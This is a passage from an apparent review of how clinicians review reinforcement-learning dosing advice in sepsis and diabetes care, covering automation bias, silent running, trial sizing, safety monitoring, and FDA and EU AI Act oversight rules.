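Doctors who saw one recommendation often chose a treatment next to it, such as the same amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan. When the advice was poor, these neighbouring choices were optimal far more often than choices further away. Doctors were again negotiating with the advice, but here it seems to have helped. With only six cases, though, the result depends heavily on how close the best treatments happened to be to the recommended ones.

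The doctors also showed automation bias. Without advice, 8.0% of their choices matched the treatment that the model would have recommended. When they saw the recommendation, 26.8% did, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. The options to consider had a similar effect. Some doctors found it confusing when these options contradicted each other, and one complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

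Poor warnings about options to avoid caused a different error, putting doctors off treatments that the experts rated highly. In cases with poor warnings, 15.5% of unaided doctors chose one of the treatments that the model would have warned against, but only 4.1% did so after seeing the warning. This matters for programs that learn which treatments to avoid, such as the one by Fatemi and colleagues, because a false warning can stop a doctor from giving a drug that the patient needs.

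Before the experiment, the model had also done well on past records, where its estimated value for 6,928 test patients was significantly higher than the doctors'. But for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, or for whom the model rated very different treatments as plausible, its estimated value was lower than the doctors', though not significantly. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) followed six intensive care teams on their rounds and then watched 25 physicians in specialist training use several kinds of AI information. The participants valued support most for complex patients like these, where practice varies and guidelines leave room for judgement. If a system is reliable only in simple cases, doctors may learn to trust it there and then rely on its poor advice in difficult ones.

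### Subtle errors and long use

The 83% from the simulation suite is probably higher than a hospital should expect, mainly because the errors were so extreme. Nagendran and colleagues chose them to find out how often doctors would miss even the most dangerous advice. Developers can block many such doses automatically with written safety rules. The doctor would then be responsible mostly for errors that no rule describes, which this experiment did not include. The mammogram study shows how badly radiologists can do when a wrong suggestion looks plausible. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a small 2026 experiment in which participants, mostly nurses, trusted incorrect advice less than correct advice but still accepted half of the incorrect advice. Neither result applies directly to sepsis doses, but both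 make it unwise to assume that doctors would catch 83% of subtle errors.

The procedure may also have helped the doctors, because they had to choose a dose before they saw the advice and so had something to compare it with. Safety training for clinicians often recommends making this kind of independent assessment first. The 2026 article *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* warns of anchoring, in which the machine's first answer shapes all the reasoning that follows. If the hospital's software displays a recommended dose as soon as the doctor opens the record, the doctor loses that protection. Developers who cite the 83% should therefore make their software ask for the doctor's own dose first, or repeat the experiment with the screen they plan to use.

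There was no time pressure in the suite either, whereas a doctor on a ward may have several deteriorating patients. The 2025 review *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports wide concern that people rely too much on such systems when rushed or overworked. Doctors made one decision per patient, so they never saw the effect of a dose and could not correct a mistake an hour later. They also don't normally prescribe an exact hourly dose. They set a target, such as a MAP of 65, and the nurse adjusts the drug to reach it. On a ward, the nurse might therefore notice a bad dose that the doctor had missed. All the doctors took part at one centre, and many were volunteers who may have been unusually interested in the subject.

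Researchers could test subtler errors with the same equipment. The rebuilt AI Clinician's advice for the heart-surgery patient would be a good case, because it broke no written rule. Researchers could mention the fluid in her lungs in the handover note for some doctors and leave it out for others. If both groups accepted the advice equally often, the doctors would not be using the information that makes it unsafe.

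Long use is much harder to study this way. No session in which clinicians used the advice lasted more than about an hour, which is too short to become bored with a system or dependent on it. A third of the recommendations in the simulation suite were unsafe, so doctors had good reason to stay alert. If only 2% were unsafe, presenting the same 76 unsafe recommendations would take 3,800 trials, or 100 simulated patients for each of the 38 doctors. At the planned seven minutes per patient, each doctor would need nearly 12 hours.

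## Silent running and trials in patients

Ordinary care produces decisions much faster than a simulation suite does. About 270 patients with sepsis generate 3,800 decisions, which a hospital can use to test a policy before anyone relies on it. In silent running, the system works on live patient data, but the staff giving care can't see its advice. If the advice looks sound, doctors can start to see it under supervision. Researchers can then run a randomised trial comparing patients treated with and without the advice.

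| Stage | Who sees the advice | What clinicians do | What the stage can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Reviewers outside the treating team | Rate the hidden recommendations | Faults in the live data, unsafe advice |
| Supervised use | The treating doctor | Approve, change or reject each dose and record why | How doctors use the advice, common harms |
| Randomised trial | Treating doctors in one arm only | Decide on doses as before, while colleagues judge harms without knowing the arm and a board can stop the trial | Whether patients do better or worse |

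### Rating hidden recommendations

Silent running is the first test in which a policy can't use later measurements by accident, because they don't exist yet. If the system gives advice at 16:00 and the laboratory reports a 15:30 blood sample at 16:40, the policy can't use that result. Engineers should save every recommendation as the system makes it, then rerun the policy on the completed record a few days later. If the two recommendations differ, late or corrected data changed the advice, and an evaluation based on the completed record would describe advice that the ward would never have received.

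The raters should be intensive care doctors who are not treating the patient. They should see what the treating doctor could see at the time but not what happened next, since knowing that a patient died makes almost any dose look worse. Showing them the doctor's dose and the policy's dose without labels also helps, because their opinion of AI then can't affect the rating.

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), three specialists compared the policy's insulin plan with the treating doctor's plan in 40 past cases from a hospital that had not supplied training data. They preferred the policy's plan 64.2% of the time, and 65.8% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later. Repeating a review is a simple way to check the raters' consistency, although similar totals don't prove that they made the same choice in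 each case.

The hospital also needs a rule for emergencies. If a rater notices that a patient has had a MAP of 50 for an hour and nobody has reacted, the rater should warn the treating doctor. The run is then no longer silent for that patient, so the researchers should record the warning and analyse the case separately.

Silent running tests only the policy's next step. Suppose the policy recommends a low dose of norepinephrine at noon, but the doctor, who can't see this, gives fluid instead. At 16:00, the policy receives data from a patient who has had fluid, so nobody learns how it would have followed up its own choice. A policy could therefore look sensible at every step and still harm patients if followed for a whole day. Silent running also can't show how doctors would react to the advice.

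### What 3,000 safe decisions can show

Suppose raters review 3,000 hidden recommendations and find none unsafe. The true rate of unsafe advice could still be above zero. If it is $p$ and the decisions are independent, the chance of finding none in $n$ decisions is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% confidence limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

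For 3,000 decisions, the limit is 0.1%. That would be much lower than the rate for the retrained AI Clinician, which broke a written safety rule in 1.9% of decisions on past records, or about 57 in 3,000. But even a rate of 0.1% would mean 14 unsafe recommendations a year in a hospital that treats 1,000 patients with sepsis annually.

The decisions are not independent. At 14 per patient, 3,000 decisions come from about 214 patients, and a policy that handles a patient well at noon will probably handle the same patient well at four o'clock. A standard correction divides the number of decisions by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of decisions per patient and $\rho$ measures how alike a patient's decisions are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

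| Similarity of decisions on one patient ($\rho$) | Equivalent number of independent decisions | Upper limit on the rate of unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.2 | 833 | 0.36% |
| 1 | 214 | 1.4% |

Researchers can avoid most of this problem by reviewing one randomly chosen decision from each of 3,000 patients. This sample takes much longer to collect but no longer to review.

The calculation also assumes that raters recognise every unsafe recommendation. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles. The result applies to one version of the policy in the hospitals where it ran. If the developers retrain the policy, the count has to start again.

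### Insulin doses approved twice a day

The closest example of these steps comes from diabetes care. Wang and colleagues' policy recommended insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes in hospital. It learned from the records of 12,981 inpatients in Shanghai, partly by imitating doctors and partly by searching for better glucose control in a learned model of patients. Because of the imitation, its doses differed from doctors' doses by only about 1.1 units on average in test records, so doctors had less reason to object to them than they would to the AI Clinician's recommendations.

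Before the trial, three specialists reviewed 40 of the policy's plans for 20 current patients at the bedside. The hospital treated patients according to the plans they adopted, so this was supervised use rather than silent running. When the specialists repeated the review after working with the system for at least two weeks, they adopted 77.5% of the plans. Wang and colleagues report this as an increase of 31.25% and interpret it as growing trust. The adoption rate in the first review was therefore about 59% if the increase is relative, or 46% if it is absolute. If the second review covered the same plans, as their description suggests, the increase reflects a change in the doctors' opinion rather than better advice.

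The trial ran from June to October 2022. Sixteen patients received insulin according to the policy for up to five days. The doctor in charge confirmed the doses twice a day and could adopt or reject each recommendation. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. The patients did not know about the policy's role, and the trial had no comparison group.

| | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
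| Average blood glucose (mmol/L) | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Time with glucose between 3.9 and 10.0 | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time with glucose below 3.9 | 1.2% | 1.3% |

No patient had severe low blood glucose. The doctors rated the system 4.29 out of 5 for safety and 4.14 for overall satisfaction.

The trial shows that a hospital can connect such a policy to its records, that doctors will use it, and that glucose control can improve without an obvious increase in low readings. It can't show that the policy caused the improvement, because these patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, with standard meals and doctors adjusting their insulin, and most would probably have improved anyway. To calculate how many patients they needed, Wang and colleagues assumed from earlier studies and patients that glucose would start at about 11 and fall by 2.5 when doctors adjusted the insulin, and in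 the trial it fell by exactly 2.5. The policy may have done as well as doctors usually do, which would be useful if it saves time, but there is no sign that it did better.

Sixteen patients are also too few to rule out serious harm. None had severe low glucose, but by the calculation above, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 17% of patients.

A sepsis trial would be harder than the diabetes trial. A finger-prick test shows insulin's effect within hours, but survival takes weeks to measure. The diabetes policy was trained on data that excluded people with acute illness, and its trial excluded anyone with a dangerous complication such as ketoacidosis or with surgery planned. Intensive care patients are acutely ill, and their condition can change completely between two decisions.

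### Intensive care policies so far

Prospective studies of any kind of AI are rare in intensive care. *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine* cites a 2021 review of 494 studies, of which only 18 were prospective. For RL, the 2023 systematic review found only comparisons based on past records. The three studies that Frost and Harris cite on the scarcity of prospective trials all come from outside intensive care, covering inpatient diabetes (the Shanghai trial), brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and incontinence after prostate surgery. There could still be an intensive care trial that is under way or unpublished, which might appear only in a trial registry.

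The published studies of the AI Clinician and VentPilot did not use either policy to treat patients, and new work still relies on past records. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (August 2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained a policy for steroid doses on one American database and tested it on another.

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as the OVISS study, used RL to learn when to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor that doctors may add to norepinephrine. All the data on its 14,453 patients came from past records, so it was not a trial, though its size and its publication in *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, make it easy to mistake for one. According to a 2025 summary of the same title from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM),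 the policy learned from 3,608 patients treated in California between 2012 and 2023 and was validated on the other 10,845.

Lesnick reports in a JournalFeed summary that the policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. So the policy and the doctors disagreed about whether to give the drug at all for at least 56% of patients. The policy also recommended starting it earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for the doctors. Patients whose treatment matched the policy were less likely to die in hospital, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81.

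Like VentPilot's, this evidence rests on agreement between clinicians and the policy, so an unrecorded difference between the patients could explain the association. The headline of CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* presents it as an effect. In the article, the intensive care doctor Natalie Achamallah says OVISS does not show that RL makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this policy's rule for when to start, so they don't refute it, but they are a good reason to run a trial before changing practice.

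### Kidney-injury alerts that changed care

Even a tool that only gives information and leaves every decision to the doctor should be tested in a trial. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested such a tool in six American hospitals. The software checked patients for a rise in creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. When it found one, it showed a pop-up to anyone who opened the patient's record and had authority to order treatment. The alert used a fixed rule, not machine learning. It linked to a list of low-risk tests but recommended no treatment. Ethics boards waived patients' consent because the risk seemed minimal.

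The computer randomly assigned 6,030 patients to the alert or to usual care. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had worsening kidney injury, received dialysis or died, so the alert made no clear difference overall. The results for deaths alone differed greatly between the two types of hospital.

| Deaths within 14 days | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) |
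| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) |
| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) |

Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the hospitals, but they chose the split between teaching and non-teaching hospitals after seeing the data, and they describe the finding as "hypothesis generating". Some facts make chance a less likely explanation. The difference in deaths in the non-teaching hospitals had a P value of 0.003. The death rate with usual care matched the rate in those hospitals two years earlier, so the alert group was the unusual one. Adjusting for differences between patients reduced the relative risk from 1.82 to 1.58 but did not eliminate the increase.

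Nobody found the cause of the deaths. Doctors gave intravenous fluid slightly more often after an alert, although the alert did not include that advice, but this did not explain the deaths. Drugs, specialist consultations and the number of other alerts did not explain them either. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the alert may have distracted staff from more important work or made them feel they had to act.

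Later studies have not settled whether the harm was real. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, though kidney injury worsened in fewer patients. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert with a set of recommended measures in 2,208 patients. Staff diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but the patients did no better.

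Festor and colleagues cite the 2021 trial as a warning because, they write, the alert had performed well on past data. Such data can show that software detects kidney injury correctly, but not what a busy doctor will do or neglect after the pop-up. A policy that recommends a dose of vasopressor can cause harm much more directly than this alert could.

### Judging harms and stopping a trial

Doctors in a trial of treatment advice know which patients are in the advice arm because they can see the advice on screen. The adjudicators who judge harms should not know, because harms other than death can require interpretation. For example, they may have to decide whether a dangerous heart rhythm resulted from too much vasopressor or from the sepsis itself, and a doctor who distrusts the system may be quicker to blame it. A coordinator should therefore remove any mention of the advice before adjudicators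 review the doses that patients received, the readings and the notes.

Adjudicators also need to judge whether the recommendations were unsafe, but seeing a recommendation would normally reveal which trial arm the patient was in. Researchers can solve this by running the policy silently in the usual-care arm. Every patient then has a list of recommendations, and the adjudicator can't tell whether the doctor saw them. Wilson and colleagues similarly had their software generate hidden alerts for patients in usual care, so that they could record which staff opened those patients' records and how often.

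A data and safety monitoring board of independent clinicians and statisticians reviews the results during the trial and can recommend stopping it. The board of the kidney trial made four assessments, including a formal analysis when half the patients had joined. The guideline was to stop if the P value was 0.001 or less for benefit, or 0.005 or less for harm, so the trial could be stopped for harm on weaker evidence than for benefit.

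But these analyses combined all six hospitals. Even at the end of the trial, 8.9% of patients in both arms had died, so the combined death rates gave the board no reason to worry. A board that supervises a treatment policy should see results for each hospital separately. It can't stop the trial at every bad result, though, because with ten hospitals and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% if the policy has no effect anywhere. After a bad result in one hospital, the board should read that hospital's cases and perhaps pause the advice there while it does so.

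The board also should not wait for a difference in deaths if it can see an unsafe dose and its consequences. If one patient collapses after a doctor follows the policy's advice to stop a vasopressor abruptly, that is enough reason to pause the trial and check whether the policy would give the same advice again.

### Patients needed to show fewer deaths

About 22% of the patients in the AI Clinician's data died. Suppose a new policy would reduce this to 20%, which is a large benefit for a change in dosing. The number of patients needed in each arm is roughly

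$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two death rates. The value of $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. This gives

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.1716 + 0.16)}{0.02^2} \approx 6{,}500$$

The trial would need about 13,000 patients in total. For a 90% chance of detecting the difference, it would need about 8,700 in each arm.

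| Death rate falls from 22% to | Patients per arm (80% chance of detection) | Where the lower rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6,500 | A plausible benefit |
| 18.6% | 2,200 | The odds ratio of 0.81 from OVISS, if it were an effect |
| 2% | 40 | The upper end of the death rate implied by the AI Clinician's estimated value |

Researchers should not plan a trial around a value estimated from past records. If the AI Clinician's estimated value were correct, a trial in a few dozen patients would prove it, but nobody expects such a small trial to be enough.

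Trials of the necessary size are possible. The ten randomised trials of computer aids in intensive care reviewed by Munoz and colleagues averaged about 10,000 patients. But doctors who treat patients in both arms may learn from the advice and use it for everyone, which hides any difference between the arms. Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole intensive care units to one arm or the other, but the trial must then be larger because patients in one unit tend to have similar outcomes. The correction for repeated decisions applies here too. With 200 patients per unit and a correlation of only 0.01 between their outcomes, the trial would need three times as many patients.

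A smaller trial could measure something that changes faster than mortality, such as hours with a MAP above 65 or days on a vasopressor. These measures are reasonable for an early trial meant to find faults. They would not show that patients benefit, because some treatments improve such measures without saving lives.

### Doctor and policy together

Having doctors review each dose protects patients, but it also means that patients receive only the advice the doctors approve. The trial therefore tests the policy and its reviewers together, and its safety results may not apply with different reviewers.

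If $u$ is the share of recommendations that are unsafe and $s$ is the share of those that doctors stop, then $u(1-s)$ is the share of all recommendations that are unsafe and reach patients. The table uses $u = 2\%$.

| Quality of review | Unsafe recommendations stopped | Unsafe doses that reach patients, per 10,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| As in the simulation suite | 83% | 34 |
| Weaker | 50% | 100 |
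| None | 0% | 200 |

The policy is identical in all three rows. A trial with careful reviewers might report very few harms, and a hospital with tired or inexperienced staff could then install the same software and see three times as many. Doctors could also check less carefully as the trial goes on, as they get used to sensible advice.

The diabetes trial shows how easily this can happen. It took place on a specialist diabetes ward, but Wang and colleagues suggest that the system could be especially helpful to junior doctors and doctors from other specialties, who are less likely to recognise a bad insulin dose. They also describe the system as designed for a closed loop, in which software follows the patient's glucose and adjusts treatment. In their trial a doctor confirmed doses twice a day, so it doesn't show whether a version without that step would be safe. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the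 recommended doses, but the policy's safety without them depends on the other 9.8%. If those doses would have caused severe low glucose, the trial was safe because doctors stepped in. If the doctors just preferred slightly different doses, the trial's safety owed more to the policy itself.

Doctors' filtering of the advice can also hide a benefit. Suppose a policy would reduce deaths from 22% to 20% if doctors always followed it, but they reject 30% of its advice, and the rejected advice is as good as the rest. The death rate would fall only to about 20.6%. Detecting that takes about 13,400 patients per arm, twice as many as if doctors followed all the advice. If the trial found no difference, researchers would not know whether the policy was useless or doctors had rejected its best recommendations. Doctors are most likely to reject the most unusual recommendations, so the trial would provide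 the least evidence about the advice that researchers also can't evaluate from past records.

### Records that separate the two

Researchers can estimate the policy's error rate and the doctors' contribution separately if the software keeps the right records from the start. They can't reconstruct most of these records later, because clinical notes seldom explain why a doctor chose a dose.

| What to record | What it makes possible |
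|---|---|
| Version of the policy, and every input with its time of arrival | Reproducing the recommendation exactly |
| The recommendation, whether a safety rule blocked it, and whether the screen displayed it | Measuring the policy's own error rate |
| The dose the doctor planned before seeing the advice | Telling doctors who followed the advice from those who already agreed |
| The dose ordered and the dose given, with times | Finding partial changes, delays and corrections by nurses |
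| Who decided, their experience, and how long they looked at the advice | Describing how strong the review was |
| The reason for rejecting or changing the advice | Telling a safety concern from a preference |
| A blinded expert's verdict on a random sample of recommendations, whether or not doctors followed them | Counting unsafe advice that doctors stopped and unsafe advice that they missed |

In an invented example, experts judge 3,000 recommendations from the advice arm and find 45 (1.5%) unsafe. Doctors had stopped 39 of these (87%) and followed the other 6, so 0.2% of all recommendations led to an unsafe dose. Another hospital that expects its own doctors to stop only half of the unsafe advice should plan for 0.75% of recommendations leading to an unsafe dose, nearly four times the trial's figure. The 87% is uncertain because it is based on only 45 unsafe recommendations, so the hospital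 should also consider lower values.

Keeping these records takes time, and too many questions would make doctors careless. The software can save most items automatically. It could ask for a planned dose at a random tenth of decisions, and for a reason only when the doctor's dose is far from the recommended one. A short list of reasons is enough, with options such as "unsafe for this patient", "the system lacks a relevant fact" and "I prefer another dose". Asking for a planned dose may make doctors more careful, so researchers should compare those decisions with the rest before assuming ordinary use is equally safe.

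Even complete records can't show what would have happened if a doctor had followed advice they rejected. A trial could test some of this advice. When the policy and the doctor disagree, the software could ask whether the doctor finds both doses acceptable and, if so, choose between them at random. Patients would receive only doses their doctor considered acceptable, and comparing outcomes would show whether the policy's choice was better in those cases. Advice the doctor considers dangerous would remain untested, as it should unless other evidence gives doctors reason to change their minds.

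## What regulators and reporting standards ask of human review

Records of planned, recommended and ordered doses show how well doctors review a policy's advice, but regulators mostly consider whether the product's design allows doctors to review it at all. In the United States, this helps decide whether the software counts as a medical device. In the European Union, human oversight is one of several requirements for products that are already regulated.

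### The American exemption for decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software that meets four conditions. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets them. The FDA issued it on 6 January and corrected it on 29 January.

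| Condition for the exemption | A policy that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses |
|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from sensors | Probably fails, because it uses repeated readings from bedside monitors |
| It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or guidelines | Passes for single laboratory results, but not for patterns of readings |
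| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Fails if it gives one exact dose, but could pass with a list of options |
| It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and not rely primarily on it | Fails, because the decision is urgent and the basis is hard to review |

Software has to meet all four conditions, so one failure is enough to make it a device.

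The first condition depends on how often someone measures the patient. The FDA treats a single blood pressure result as medical information, but it treats hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern, even if the software takes them from the patient's record. The AI Clinician summarises four hours of readings at a time, which is much closer to a pattern than to a single result.

The FDA accepts recommendations that list treatment options, ranked or not, but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". As an exception, it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. This exception hardly fits sepsis, where intensive care doctors with the same information about a patient choose very different doses. A developer could show several doses instead of one, although doctors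 in the largest experiment did no better with a list than with no advice.

Urgency rules out the exemption more clearly. The FDA does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive decision to meet the review condition, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the recommendation. Earlier guidance dealt with urgency under the recommendation condition. According to the National Law Review, the 6 January version removed most of that language but left it in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. The 29 January correction deleted such a reference. Despite the change, an urgent dosing policy still does not qualify for the exemption.

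The guidance sets no limit in minutes or hours, but its examples suggest what counts as urgent. Software that predicts an event within the next 24 hours is subject to the device rules, and so is an alarm that detects sepsis. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can be exempt. Software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluid is also exempt, provided it meets the review condition. A policy that changes norepinephrine every four hours in a patient with septic shock clearly counts as urgent.

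### When the only reason is a higher value

Time pressure aside, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe, in plain language, the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. The output should also give the doctor relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected readings. The doctor should be able to understand how the software's logic applies to that patient.

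Now suppose that the screen recommends 848 mL of fluid with a vasopressor because that treatment has an estimated value of 71, compared with 64 for usual care. (The rebuilt AI Clinician recommended these doses for the heart-surgery patient, but the values are invented.) The doctor can't check either number, because each depends on a long chain of predicted states and later treatments, and the predictions are based on other patients' records, which the doctor can't read.

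In one FDA example, software that ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies can qualify for the exemption if it identifies the studies that best match the patient, provides the full reports and summarises the strength of each study. An oncologist can then read the evidence and disagree with the ranking. In another example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. It doesn't qualify because it doesn't give the doctor enough information about its inputs, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables influenced the recommendation. A dosing policy that displays only values resembles the mammogram software, even if its database is large.

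A developer could do better by showing the records behind the advice. For the heart-surgery patient, the screen could show that only 6 of 632 similar patients received the recommended treatment, so a doctor would immediately see how little evidence there was. But the count wouldn't be the full basis of the advice, and it wouldn't show whether those six patients were healthier to begin with. A doctor can therefore use such counts to reject weak advice, but not to confirm that plausible advice is right.

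Failing the test makes a policy's software a device rather than banning it, and the FDA can then require evidence that it is safe and effective. Exempt software can reach hospitals without the FDA reviewing it as a device, which makes the doctor's own review a much more important safeguard. But the test concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet it, but the guidance does not call for measuring how often doctors catch bad advice.

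A pump that followed the policy without waiting for a doctor wouldn't qualify for the exemption either, because it would make no recommendation to a professional. The FDA's 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control covers devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment automatically. It recommends that developers analyse how sensors, software, users and differences between patients could cause harm. The device should switch to a defined fallback mode when it can no longer control treatment safely, and clinicians need enough information to notice this and take over. Developers may use simulated patients as evidence, but should show that the simulator is credible for that purpose.

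### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies some systems as high-risk and requires, among other things, that people can oversee them. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the oversight rule, requires that these systems be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The developer must build in the necessary oversight measures, identify measures for the hospital to put in place, or do both. The article also lists five things that the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

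| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for a dosing policy |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | See how many similar patients received the treatment, and which readings are missing or late |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Receive training, and choose a dose before the screen shows the policy's |
| Interpret the output correctly | See when several doses have nearly the same estimated value |
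| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Order another dose easily, and know that a litre of fluid is much harder to take back than a vasopressor dose |
| Stop the system in a safe state | Switch off the advice or, with an automatic pump, take over at the current dose |

The last row matters most for automation. A stop button that cut off norepinephrine could make the patient's blood pressure collapse within minutes, so it would not meet the legal requirement of a safe state.

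Article 14 requires the design to enable these actions, but doesn't require anyone to check each recommendation. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but there is no such rule for drug doses. Article 26 requires a hospital that deploys a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

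### Which devices, and from when

According to GMP Publishing's summary of joint guidance from the EU's device and AI coordination groups, a medical device counts as a high-risk AI system if it meets two conditions. The AI must be the device itself or a safety component of it, and the device must need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. Current device law requires this assessment for software that informs treatment decisions, and puts the software in the highest device class if a wrong decision could cause death. A commercial policy for vasopressor doses would therefore almost certainly be high-risk.

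Article 14 does not yet apply to such a product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the date for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The earlier date of 2 December 2027 applies to uses listed separately in Annex III of the AI Act, such as certain biometric systems. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

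In December 2025, the Commission proposed taking medical devices largely out of the AI Act and regulating their AI through device law. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the Council and Parliament did not adopt this in their agreement of 7 May 2026. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry association MedTech Europe expresses disappointment, since it had wanted a single set of rules for medical technology. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, argues in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that developers must meet the same requirements either way, because these would otherwise have moved into device law.

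The details could still change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that some of the AI Act's requirements can be limited. It may limit Article 14, among others, provided the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The December 2025 proposal to revise device law, which is a separate procedure, also includes changes to the AI Act's list of product laws (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

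If a company lawfully puts a system on the market before August 2028, the high-risk rules apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For RL systems, this exemption will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change. It probably should, since Gottesman and colleagues found that rerunning the same method from a new random start can produce a very different policy.

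### What the reporting standards ask for

Reporting standards are checklists of what a published study should state. Journals often ask authors to follow them, but they aren't law. Three apply to AI in patient care. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early, usually small, evaluations in live clinical use. SPIRIT-AI (2020) adds items to the general standard for trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI (2020) adds items to the one for reports of randomised trials.

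DECIDE-AI is the reporting guideline most relevant to human review. Under it, researchers should describe the users and how they were trained, how the output appeared to them, and who made the final decision and how. In the results, they should report how far users agreed with the system, why users departed from its recommendations, and when users changed their minds because of it. To report these changes of mind, researchers need a record of what the doctor planned before seeing the advice. They should also state how they defined and found significant errors, how often these happened, whether anyone could correct them, and what harm or risk followed.

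Researchers following SPIRIT-AI should describe how they plan to identify and analyse the system's errors, and those following CONSORT-AI should report the results. Under both standards, researchers who don't do such an analysis should justify that choice. Both also cover the version of the algorithm, the handling of poor or missing input data, the skills users need, and how the output contributes to decisions. Neither has a separate item for the number of overrides. A large trial could therefore satisfy CONSORT-AI without reporting the share of unsafe advice that doctors stopped, even though its safety results would depend heavily on that share.

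A typical RL study, such as the AI Clinician paper of 2018, is far from answering these questions. The table shows which of them a study of this design could answer. It is not a criticism of the paper's reporting, because the paper appeared before all three standards and did not test the system in live care.

| Item | Could the 2018 study answer it? |
|---|---|
| Input data | Yes, 48 variables from the patient's record |
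| Version of the algorithm | Yes, one final policy chosen from 500 |
| Output, and how users saw it | Only the output, 25 combinations of doses |
| Users and their training | No, the system had no users |
| Who made the final decision, and how | No, doctors had made every decision years earlier |
| Agreement, overrides and reasons | No |
| How researchers defined and found errors | Yes, in principle, with written rules like those Festor and colleagues applied in 2022 |
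| Harm to patients | No, the policy treated nobody |

The row on agreement is easy to misread because the paper compares the policy's doses with the doctors' doses. Those doctors never saw a recommendation, so they could not accept or override one, and a matching dose is not evidence of review.

The Shanghai insulin trial comes much closer to meeting DECIDE-AI because doctors accepted or rejected real recommendations. Its adoption rate measures how often they agreed, but DECIDE-AI also calls for the reasons behind the rejections, which matter more for safety.

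### Required oversight and effective oversight

Regulators have good reasons to want a person involved. A doctor may know about fluid in the lungs or a family's wishes when the policy's inputs don't include them, and can respond to situations that no developer foresaw. Article 14 of the AI Act aims human oversight particularly at risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements, which include risk management, data quality and accuracy. The FDA recognises that people rely more on automated suggestions when they must act quickly, and it denies the exemption in those cases.

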